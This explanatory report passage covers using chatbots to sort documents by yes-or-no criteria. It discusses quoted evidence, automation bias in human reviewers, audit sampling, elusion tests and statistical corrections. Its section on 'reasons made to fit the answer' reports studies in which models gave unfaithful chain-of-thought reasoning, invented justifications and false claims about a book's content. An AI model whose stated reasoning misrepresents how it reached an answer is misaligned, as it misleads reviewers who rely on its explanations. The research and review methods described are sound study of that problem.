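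Anyone with the text can search for a quotation. If the words aren't there, the quotation is wrong and the "yes" should be rechecked. A match shows only that the words appear in the text. "They spent the night together" could come from a love scene or from an account of two climbers stuck on a ledge, and the sentence before it may reveal that the narrator is lying. An ellipsis can also hide a "not", and Zhang and colleagues' software accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle.

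Someone therefore has to read the passage and decide whether it meets the criterion, though this is much quicker than reading the whole text.

A "no" about whether a book contains a sex act has no line to cite, so a model told to quote evidence for one can only offer an irrelevant passage or describe the book in general terms. In the Harvard test, Llama 2 70B defended *The Bluest Eye* by claiming that it had no explicit language or graphic descriptions, which is false. A search for matching words could not have exposed the error, because the claim quoted nothing. (Some questions do allow a quotation for "no". A record that gives a patient's age as 54 settles whether the patient is under 18.)

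### Reasons made to fit the answer

Even when a reason is accurate, it may not be why the model gave its answer. Models can easily produce reasons for a conclusion they are given. In its test, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked five models, all now obsolete, to write a short justification for removing *The Bluest Eye* from a library's shelves as unsuitable for children. Of 275 responses, about 31% argued for removal outright and another 44% did so with reservations. Llama 2 70B consistently refused. The prompt asked for only one side of the argument, so the responses don't show how the models would have answered a neutral question. But a librarian who saw only the justifications might have thought the models had assessed the book and found it unsuitable.

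Models can also produce reasons for a "yes" when the question is neutral and they have the whole text. Thelwall gave his three models thousands of published articles and asked whether each contained any "clear errors" in its research methods. He told them to describe the errors, copy the relevant passage and leave out anything uncertain. Gemma 3 answered "yes" for at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals. GPT-OSS-120B's rate ranged from 58% for a humanities journal to 95% for one on sustainability. Some of these answers were right, since published articles do contain errors, but when Thelwall checked claims about 30 articles, he found only two with plausible errors, and even those were too complex for him to be sure. Other claims were wrong or concerned trivia such as a missing decimal point.

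If the prompt asks for the answer first, as the NEH prompt did, the explanation can't have produced the answer. If the prompt asks for the reasoning first, the reasoning can influence the answer but may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests whether it does by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing reasoning to reach it.

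In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where models change their reasons to suit the answer. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer to exactly one question in each pair is "yes". The models answered each question ten times and had to reason step by step before each answer.

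One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no", giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 63% of 200 attempts. In one of these, the reason given was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either reason looks sound to someone who sees only that one.

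The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and if the error matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
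| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (1,024 tokens) | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are too low to rank the models, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous. None of the models is from 2026. The models had to answer questions about obscure places, people and works from memory. A model with the text in its prompt has less room to change the facts, and a reader can check them against the text.

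The contradictions may also arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, so that each answer really does follow from the facts given for it. This could explain many of the pairs. For a typical model, the facts changed between the two questions in about half of the pairs while the form of the argument stayed the same. For example, a model might give two different release dates for the same film. But in about 18% of the pairs, only the argument changed, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean inside a model before it had begun to reason.

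Allowing the models to answer "N/A" reduced the problem only a little in most cases. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 13.5% to 12.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. More reasoning sometimes made things worse. With a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear yes or no in at least one of ten attempts on 27% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, but for some questions the longer reasoning included made-up reasons for a definite answer.

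Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. If a chatbot says that a novel contains a sex act and cites a scene that isn't in the book, its explanation doesn't support the "yes". If the scene is in the book and meets the criterion, the "yes" is right, however the chatbot reached it. But a sensible general explanation that a reader can't check against the book gives very little more reason to trust the answer than the "yes" alone.

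## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Institutions that let a chatbot sort documents usually say that people check its answers, as Fox did about the humanities grants and the Department of Veterans Affairs did about its contracts. Which errors those people can catch depends on what they see. A reviewer who gets only a list of titles marked "yes" or "no" can compare it with what they already know, as the librarian in Mason City did. A reason beside each answer gives them more to judge, but they still have to open the book to tell whether Anna and the priest spend the night together in chapter 12. A reviewer who has the text can in principle catch any error. But if people read every text in full, the chatbot saves little work, so an office may have them read only the flagged ones.

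In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the chatbot flagged 143, of which 95 were false alarms, and missed two that it should have flagged. Suppose reviewers read only the flagged texts and catch 70% of the false alarms (an invented figure). They remove about 67 and leave about 28, so precision rises from 34% to 63%. They don't catch the two misses, because those are among the 857 unflagged texts.

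Reviewers can also reject correct flags. If they reject 10% of the chatbot's 48 correct flags, the office ends up with about 43 of the 50 cases it was looking for. Reviewing only the flagged texts can reduce false positives, but it cannot reduce false negatives and may add some.

### Checking an answer against the page

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested reviewers who could see the source. They showed 2,784 paid online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) The researchers wrote the claims by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such reports, so that they could control which claims were wrong and how.

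The workers were scored on the last seven tables and judged about 67% of them correctly. Four of the seven came with a wrong figure, so someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

How often they caught a mistake depended on its type.

| What was wrong with the figure | Caught by |
|---|---|
| A mistyped number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
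| A number that broke the task's rules for what counts | 31% |

The workers could have looked up the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. If the four wrong figures were one mistyped number, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, the workers accepted about a third of them. They also rejected some right answers. Only 21% accepted the correct figure for a table from BlackBerry, because recognizing it required knowing the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity.

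For the office with 95 false alarms, precision after review depends on which kind of mistake its chatbot mostly makes. If it mostly makes mistakes that a reader can see on the page, and reviewers catch 82% of them, about 17 false alarms remain and precision is 74%. If it mostly misapplies a definition, and reviewers catch 31%, about 66 remain and precision is 42%. The question "Does this relate at all to DEI?" makes the second kind of mistake more likely.

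Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 69% failure on rule-breaking figures was due to automation bias, because every worker saw a suggestion. Workers who had to find the right number themselves might have broken the same rule. Beck and colleagues think the tables with the lowest scores were simply difficult.

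### How a suggestion changes the reader

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) could measure the effect of suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* because they included a group that got none. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. The New York excerpts had 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

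People working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Without suggestions, they applied the label for people who base their decisions on data to four excerpts. With suggestions, they applied it to 19.

These figures aren't error rates. The task was subjective, and people agreed with each other only weakly to moderately even without suggestions, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been improvements. The workers rated the suggestions as somewhat to very helpful and felt more confident in their answers. But a researcher measuring how often people in New York cited data as a reason to get vaccinated would have got a very different result depending on whether the workers had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

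Scoring a model against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions makes the model look much better than it is. GPT-4's answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of people working alone, while the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

An office can easily make this mistake with yes-or-no answers if it treats every flag its reviewers accept as correct. In the 1,000-text example, reviewers who catch 70% of the false alarms accept 48 correct flags and about 28 wrong ones. The office would then calculate a precision of 53% for a chatbot whose real precision is 34%.

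Having several reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. All five people working alone agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen. The extra agreement came from the suggestion, so it isn't evidence that the labels are reliable. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot, who found that people correcting a machine's labels make more systematic errors, while people labelling from scratch make more random ones.

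### Trained professionals

Online workers have less training and less at stake than doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

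*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians given unaltered recommendations from a large language model with physicians given altered ones. The unaltered group scored 84.9% on a scale for diagnostic reasoning, and the altered group scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the altered group.

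These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the altered group's cases had no planted error. If that group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with an error. But the trial compared wrong advice with mostly good advice, so the drop of nearly 30 points reflects both losing a helpful answer and being misled by a wrong one. Some of these physicians would have missed the diagnosis even without AI. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, since everyone took it.

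Experts sometimes change few of their answers after seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. They were right to change it in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so following the AI made their judgments slightly worse overall. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560) is a share of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong.

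In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. After answering alone, they saw the answer from a system called CORA and could revise their own. CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

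In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of those cases (65%) and gave it up in the other 17. That 35% is close to the third of wrong figures that Beck and colleagues' workers seem to have accepted. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks and the people were so different, but it suggests that the 70% catch rate invented above is fairly realistic for reviewers who can check a source.

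### What reasons and sources do to a reviewer

A reason could help a reviewer spot a bad answer or make the answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two discouraging medical studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained significant errors.

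Cited sources should help reviewers more than explanations do, because reviewers can read the sources themselves. Chanda and colleagues asked each physician to judge whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, separately from whether the answer was correct. The table shows what the physicians did when only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
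|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Trusting the sources was still a sensible policy. When a source seemed to support CORA, CORA, not the physician, was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%). The physicians gained 93 right answers by switching and lost 15. They did worse, in a sense, when no source seemed to support CORA. It was still right in 50 of those 75 cases, and they ignored it in 33 of the 50.

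The numbers of wrong answers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so we can't tell whether the citations made the physicians more or less accurate.

People often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one, so a reviewer should read the text around a quotation and look for a reason it might not count as evidence. It might also help to show reviewers the texts for which the chatbot's answer differs between two runs or two wordings of the question, but they may then check the other texts less carefully.

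### A trial in which review worked

The best evidence for human review comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The trial used RECTIFIER, the system described earlier that searches patients' notes and answers questions about them. According to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025), the results appeared as a research letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) in February 2025.

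The hospital needed patients for a trial on heart failure treatment. According to the registry entry copied in Tundra Space's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a database query first picked out people who might be eligible. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 of them to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, staff read the records and decided who met the criteria. In the other, RECTIFIER did the first screening, and staff briefly reviewed only the patients it had marked as eligible.

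Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that the process with RECTIFIER found 458 eligible patients, while the manual process found 284 over the same period. Staff then phoned the eligible patients to invite them to the heart failure trial, without knowing how each had been screened. Thirty-five patients from the RECTIFIER group joined, compared with 19 from the manual group.

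The trial measured speed and recruitment, and RECTIFIER and staff together clearly did better than staff alone on both. It provides much less evidence about errors. Because the researchers assigned patients at random, the two groups should have contained about the same number of eligible people, so the 174 extra patients need an explanation. The manual staff may have run out of time before reaching every record, or they may have overlooked eligible patients in the records they read. The quick review may also have let through patients who were not eligible.

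The enrolment figures are weak evidence that the quick review did not pass many unsuitable patients. About 7.6% of the patients whom RECTIFIER and the staff judged eligible joined, compared with 6.7% of those whom staff alone judged eligible. If the quick review had passed many unsuitable patients, a lower share might have joined. But these are small numbers, and whether someone joins depends mostly on whether they want to.

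Neither count shows how many of RECTIFIER's wrong "yes" answers the staff caught, or how many eligible patients it wrongly rejected. Nobody reviewed the rejected patients as part of the process. For this purpose that may not matter much, since a hospital that finds 458 eligible patients is better off than one that finds 284, even if it missed some. (Three of the researchers, including the lead author, Ozan Unlu, reported that they had recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare.)

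A second randomised study found a smaller benefit. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, and colleagues tested AI help for staff who check whether cancer patients qualify for trials, using the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer (Winship Cancer Institute, *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*). Staff with a language model's help were right 76.5% of the time and staff without it 71.1%, but both took about 37 or 38 minutes per record. The researchers thought automation bias had limited the gain for some kinds of information. Parikh calls for randomised evidence on "where AI can quietly make things worse" in *Ravi B. Parikh*, an article that thanks the company Mendel.ai for its support.

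Schroeder and colleagues' workers didn't save time either. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without GPT-4's suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. RECTIFIER saved time because staff didn't open the records it had rejected, which also meant that they missed any it had rejected wrongly.

Adding a human reviewer may not improve on the chatbot's answers. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials in which physicians worked on cases with or without a language model. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues in 2026, physicians did better with the model than without it, but they weren't clearly better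 than the model alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the chatbot will, on average, make its answers worse by overruling it whenever they disagree. This is another reason to measure the accuracy of both before deciding whose answer should stand.

### Whether requiring review makes faulty tools acceptable

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for a person to stay in charge of government decisions made with algorithms. Green argues that the evidence is against the policies' assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and that the policies therefore do harm. They give officials and the public a false sense of security about tools that would otherwise look too unreliable to use. They also let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

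Green proposes that the institution carry the burden instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

Green attributes poor oversight partly to ordinary workload, saying that the people doing it "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). VA employees were also constrained, as they had only 255 characters in which to defend a contract.

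The later experiments suggest that Green's premise is too strong as a general claim. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught about four in five of the mistakes visible in the table, and physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment rejected 23 of 25 wrong answers that no source seemed to support. Imperfect reviewers can still be very useful, as in the 1,000-text example, where they cut the false alarms from 95 to 28.

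But whether that is an improvement depends on what the office would have done without reviewers. If it would have cancelled every flagged grant, the reviewers prevent 67 wrongful cancellations. If it would not have used a chatbot without them, the promise of human review makes the 28 wrongful cancellations possible. Green's argument is strong in the second case but weak in the first.

Human screeners working alone also miss eligible studies. In the JAMA trial, the manual process found far fewer patients, so a rule that kept RECTIFIER out of the hospital would have meant missing some of them. That trial is the kind of evidence Green wants an agency to produce before it adopts a tool. But a school district with three months to comply with a new law can't run a trial of that size (4,476 patients), so a strict version of his proposal would in practice forbid small institutions from using chatbots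 for such decisions, a result Green might well accept.

Review can also fail when the reviewer notices the errors but, like McDonald at the NEH, lacks the authority to correct them.

### Which changes to review help

Several obvious ways to make reviewers more careful had little effect in experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The sum was small and most workers couldn't win it, so a better incentive might work. People were also no more suspicious when the first three figures were all wrong than when they were all right, though the researchers had expected them to be. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people adopted most of the suggestions whether or not they were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI.

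Reviewers reject fewer figures when correcting them takes more work. Beck and colleagues had half of their workers type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The workers who had to type missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

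An office should therefore decide which mistake is worse. If a wrong "yes" would cancel a grant, reviewers should be able to reject the chatbot's answer with one click, but accepting it should take some effort, such as copying out the passage that meets the criterion. If a wrong rejection is worse, as when a hospital is looking for patients, rejecting should take more effort than accepting. Beck and colleagues tested only the effort of rejecting, so the advice about accepting is an extrapolation.

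Choosing sceptical reviewers may help more. A week before the main task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI. Those with a lower opinion of it caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This was a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

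More time may help too, though the evidence is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the simple correlation was close to zero. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so they don't seem to have given the wrong ones extra thought. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts switched wrongly (about 7%), but it made their estimates less accurate when they did switch.

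If the aim is a better decision, there is little reason to insist that reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's, though this is a common recommendation. Physicians who did so in Chanda and colleagues' study became more accurate. But Everett and colleagues tried both orders, with the AI giving either the first opinion or the second, and in both, physicians did better than with conventional resources. Schroeder and colleagues' results are a strong reason for readers not to see the chatbot's answer at all when the aim is to find out how often it is wrong.

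The evidence suggests that human review works best when the reviewer has the relevant text, is looking for a mistake that the text can reveal, and has the authority to overrule the chatbot. It seems to work much less well when the reviewer must apply a vague definition, or gets an answer and a plausible reason without the text. Writing the question so that a reader can answer it by finding something in the text should help the reviewer as much as it helps the model.

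Even if an office shows reviewers the texts marked "no", that answer may falsely reassure them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in older research on settings such as aviation, people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. A reviewer who opens a 300-page novel marked "no" may be tempted to stop reading early.

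## How much checking is enough, and of what kind?

An office that reads every text the chatbot marked "no" loses most of the time savings it hoped for. It can instead read an audit sample, a random set of texts that people judge without seeing the chatbot's answers. Checking the sample corrects few errors, but it lets the office estimate roughly how many there are.

Impressions are a poor substitute for checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers searched a real collection of documents by keyword. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found about 20%.

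### Setting up the audit

Suppose an office wants to know which of 10,000 grant descriptions state that a project selects its participants by race. Before starting, it should define the criterion in enough detail that two people working separately would apply it the same way. The definition should cover, for example, whether recruiting from a mostly Black neighbourhood counts. The office should also decide in advance how many false positives and false negatives it can accept, because once the work is finished it will be tempted to accept almost any result.

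Two people then label the same random sample of descriptions, separately and without seeing the chatbot's answers. A low kappa between them usually means the criterion is unclear. They can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criterion and label a fresh sample. Once they agree well, they settle the remaining disagreements, and their labels become the reference answers. A hundred descriptions may be enough for this step if "yes" is common, but if "yes" is rare, kappa will depend on a few cases.

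Next, someone drafts the prompt, tries it on a small practice set, looks at the mistakes and revises it. The office then tests the finished prompt on labelled texts that weren't used to write it, because the score on the practice set will be too high. If ten prompts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 95% on a set of 100 texts by luck alone.

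Ahmadia and colleagues pass on the advice that whoever writes the prompt should neither label the test texts nor see them. They suggest testing on about 1,000 random documents before running the prompt on the rest, and testing again if the prompt, the model or the kind of document changes. (Three of the five writers work for Relativity, which sells software for this kind of review.)

They also recommend a second look. After labelling the texts blind, readers see where they and the model disagreed and may change their labels, logging every change. This catches readers' mistakes but also favours the model, so the office should also report the score from before the second look.

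A random sample measures sensitivity imprecisely when "yes" is rare. If 5% of texts are true yes cases, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. A chatbot that finds 14 of the 15 has a measured sensitivity of 93%, but the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true value in at least 95% of samples) runs from 68% to nearly 100%. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the often-quoted sample size of 385, for a margin of 5 percentage points, must consist entirely of true yes cases when the aim is to measure sensitivity. At a base rate of 5%, finding that many would require reading about 7,700 texts.

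### Sampling the answers in use

Once the chatbot has sorted the texts, the office can sample its "yes" and "no" answers separately. Suppose it marked 1,000 of the 10,000 descriptions "yes" and 9,000 "no". Readers check 200 of the "yes" answers and find 120 right, which suggests about 600 true cases among the 1,000. They also check 300 of the "no" answers and find that three, or 1%, should have been "yes", which suggests about 90 missed cases among the 9,000.

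Three misses are very few to base an estimate on. The 95% interval for three out of 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the chatbot may have missed as few as 19 cases or as many as 260. Its sensitivity is about 600/690, or 87%, but it could be anywhere from 70% to 97% within those limits, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 600. If the readers had checked 1,000 "no" answers and found ten misses, the range would be roughly 45 to 165 missed cases, which is about half as wide for more than three times the reading.

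Finding no errors at all is also informative. If the true error rate is e, a random sample of n texts contains no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this at 5% gives, for small e,

n ≈ 3 / e

If an office checks a sample of 300 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% only about one such sample in 20 would contain no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 150 with no errors, the limit is 2%. The result applies only to the kind of answer sampled, so checking 300 "no" answers doesn't measure the error rate among "yes" answers. Even with an error rate below 1%, there could be up to 90 misses among 9,000 texts.

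Lawyers call the check on the "no" answers an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a search through millions of files will miss some. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2018), in *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*, defines elusion as the fraction of documents identified as irrelevant that are in fact relevant. The case concerned the price of a drug made by Mallinckrodt. The plaintiffs wanted the company to check a random sample of the documents that its keyword search had not returned, with 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points, and the court agreed. The usual formula gives a sample of

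1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

where the two 0.5s assume the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant.

In a large collection, a margin of 2 points can cover an enormous number of documents. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its search had set aside and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the full set, with a 95% interval from 60 to about 1,800. Ten days earlier, the company had handed over 54 documents. If those were all the relevant documents its search had found, it had located only about 10% of the total, or about half if the number missed was at the low end of the interval.

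Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while sensitivity (which lawyers call recall) is the share of relevant documents that the search found. An elusion rate of 0.08% therefore doesn't mean that the search found 99.92% of the relevant documents, though people often read it that way. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked relevant or irrelevant.

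Even a large elusion sample can leave recall uncertain. In a worked example by Ahmadia and colleagues, readers check 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, which gives an estimated recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The true interval is wider, because the example treats the total number of relevant documents as known when it also comes from a sample.

### Correcting a total

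In the grant example, the chatbot reported 1,000 cases, while the two samples give an estimate of 600 + 90 = 690. An office that only wants to know how many grants meet the criterion can use that estimate without any further method.

Sometimes an office has no fresh samples but knows the chatbot's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier audit. The chatbot's "yes" answers consist of the true cases it finds and the false alarms it raises, so

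observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The chatbot in the 1,000-text example had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90%, and it said "yes" to 14.3% of texts. The corrected rate is (0.143 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.043 / 0.86, or 5%, the true figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

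The formula is very sensitive to specificity when "yes" is rare. If the true specificity is 90%, an audit that measures it as 88% gives a corrected rate of 2.7%, while one that measures it as 92% gives 7.2%. The corrected rate can also be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products that a model recommended were really in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also fails when a model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but an automatic check reported none, and no correction can recover the true number from a count of zero.

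*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is least stable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it divides by their sum minus 1. The prompted model that searched Italian contracts had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 91%, so the divisor would be 0.26, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of nearly four points in the corrected rate.

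Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the interval around the corrected rate that accounts for the audit's size. Suppose the audit covered 300 random texts, 15 of them true yes cases, and the office applies the result to a very large archive. A simple version of their formula gives an interval from about 1% to 9%. The office could get a narrower interval, from about 2.5% to 7.5%, by ignoring the chatbot and using only the audit's own rate of 5%. Lee and colleagues also work out when the corrected estimate is more reliable than human labels alone.

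A better method starts from the human count and uses the chatbot to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this prediction-powered inference. For a simple rate, a later version of the method is

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (chatbot's rate in archive − chatbot's rate in sample)

Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" for 14.3% of the archive but for 45 of the 300 sampled texts, or 15%. The sample probably contains slightly more true cases than the archive does, so the 5% rate that people found in the sample should be lowered a little. The number λ reflects how much to trust the chatbot and sets how much of the 0.7-point difference to subtract. For this chatbot the best value is about one third, which gives an estimate of 4.8%.

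*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's labels are biased, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The gain may be modest. In this example, adding the chatbot's answers about the whole archive to the 300 human labels narrows the interval about as much as 120 more human labels would. If the chatbot's Matthews correlation with the human labels were 0.9 instead of 0.54, the interval would be about as narrow as one from 1,600 human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning how many labels to collect.

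Social scientists more often want to know how labels relate to something else, such as whether one party attacks immigrants more than another. Design-based supervised learning applies a similar idea to these questions. Experts label a random subset of the texts, and the differences between their labels and the machine's are used to correct the analysis of the whole set. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) reports low bias on 18 labelling tasks, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The researchers warn that the method depends on accurate expert labels and requires the whole collection at the outset.

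All of these corrections are less reliable with an old audit than with a fresh one. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the share of true yes cases differs between the archive and the audit sample, while prediction-powered estimates can become biased. But the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. GPT-5.4's specificity in the screening test, for example, would have been much higher if the set had included the easy records.

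All of these methods correct the totals but not the individual answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the automatic judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Because these partly cancelled out, the overall rate was off by only four percentage points, though about one item in eight had the wrong label. A correction can show that only about 50 of 143 flagged grants meet a criterion, but it can't identify which ones, so an office that wants to cancel grants still has to read the flagged ones.

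### Warning signs that cost less

People would have much less to read if something in the chatbot's behaviour indicated when it was likely to be wrong. A useful warning sign has to catch a large share of the errors while flagging only a small share of the texts for people to check.

Rechecking answers that differ between repeated runs catches some errors. In the test by Figalová and colleagues, the two runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 8.3% of records. Rereading those records would have recovered about 27% of the eligible studies that a single run missed. In the test by Cicek and colleagues, GPT-5 mini gave mixed answers on 13.2% of hypotheses over ten runs, and about 30% of all its wrong answers were on those hypotheses. In both tests, errors were much more common than average where the answers changed, but about 70% of errors occurred where the chatbot gave the same answer every time.

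Comparing answers from different models can catch more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. So for at least 83% of the best model's errors, some other model had the right answer. Checking every question on which the models disagreed would catch those errors, but with 15 models, some of them weaker, it would also flag many questions that the best model got right.

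Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. A majority vote of all 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

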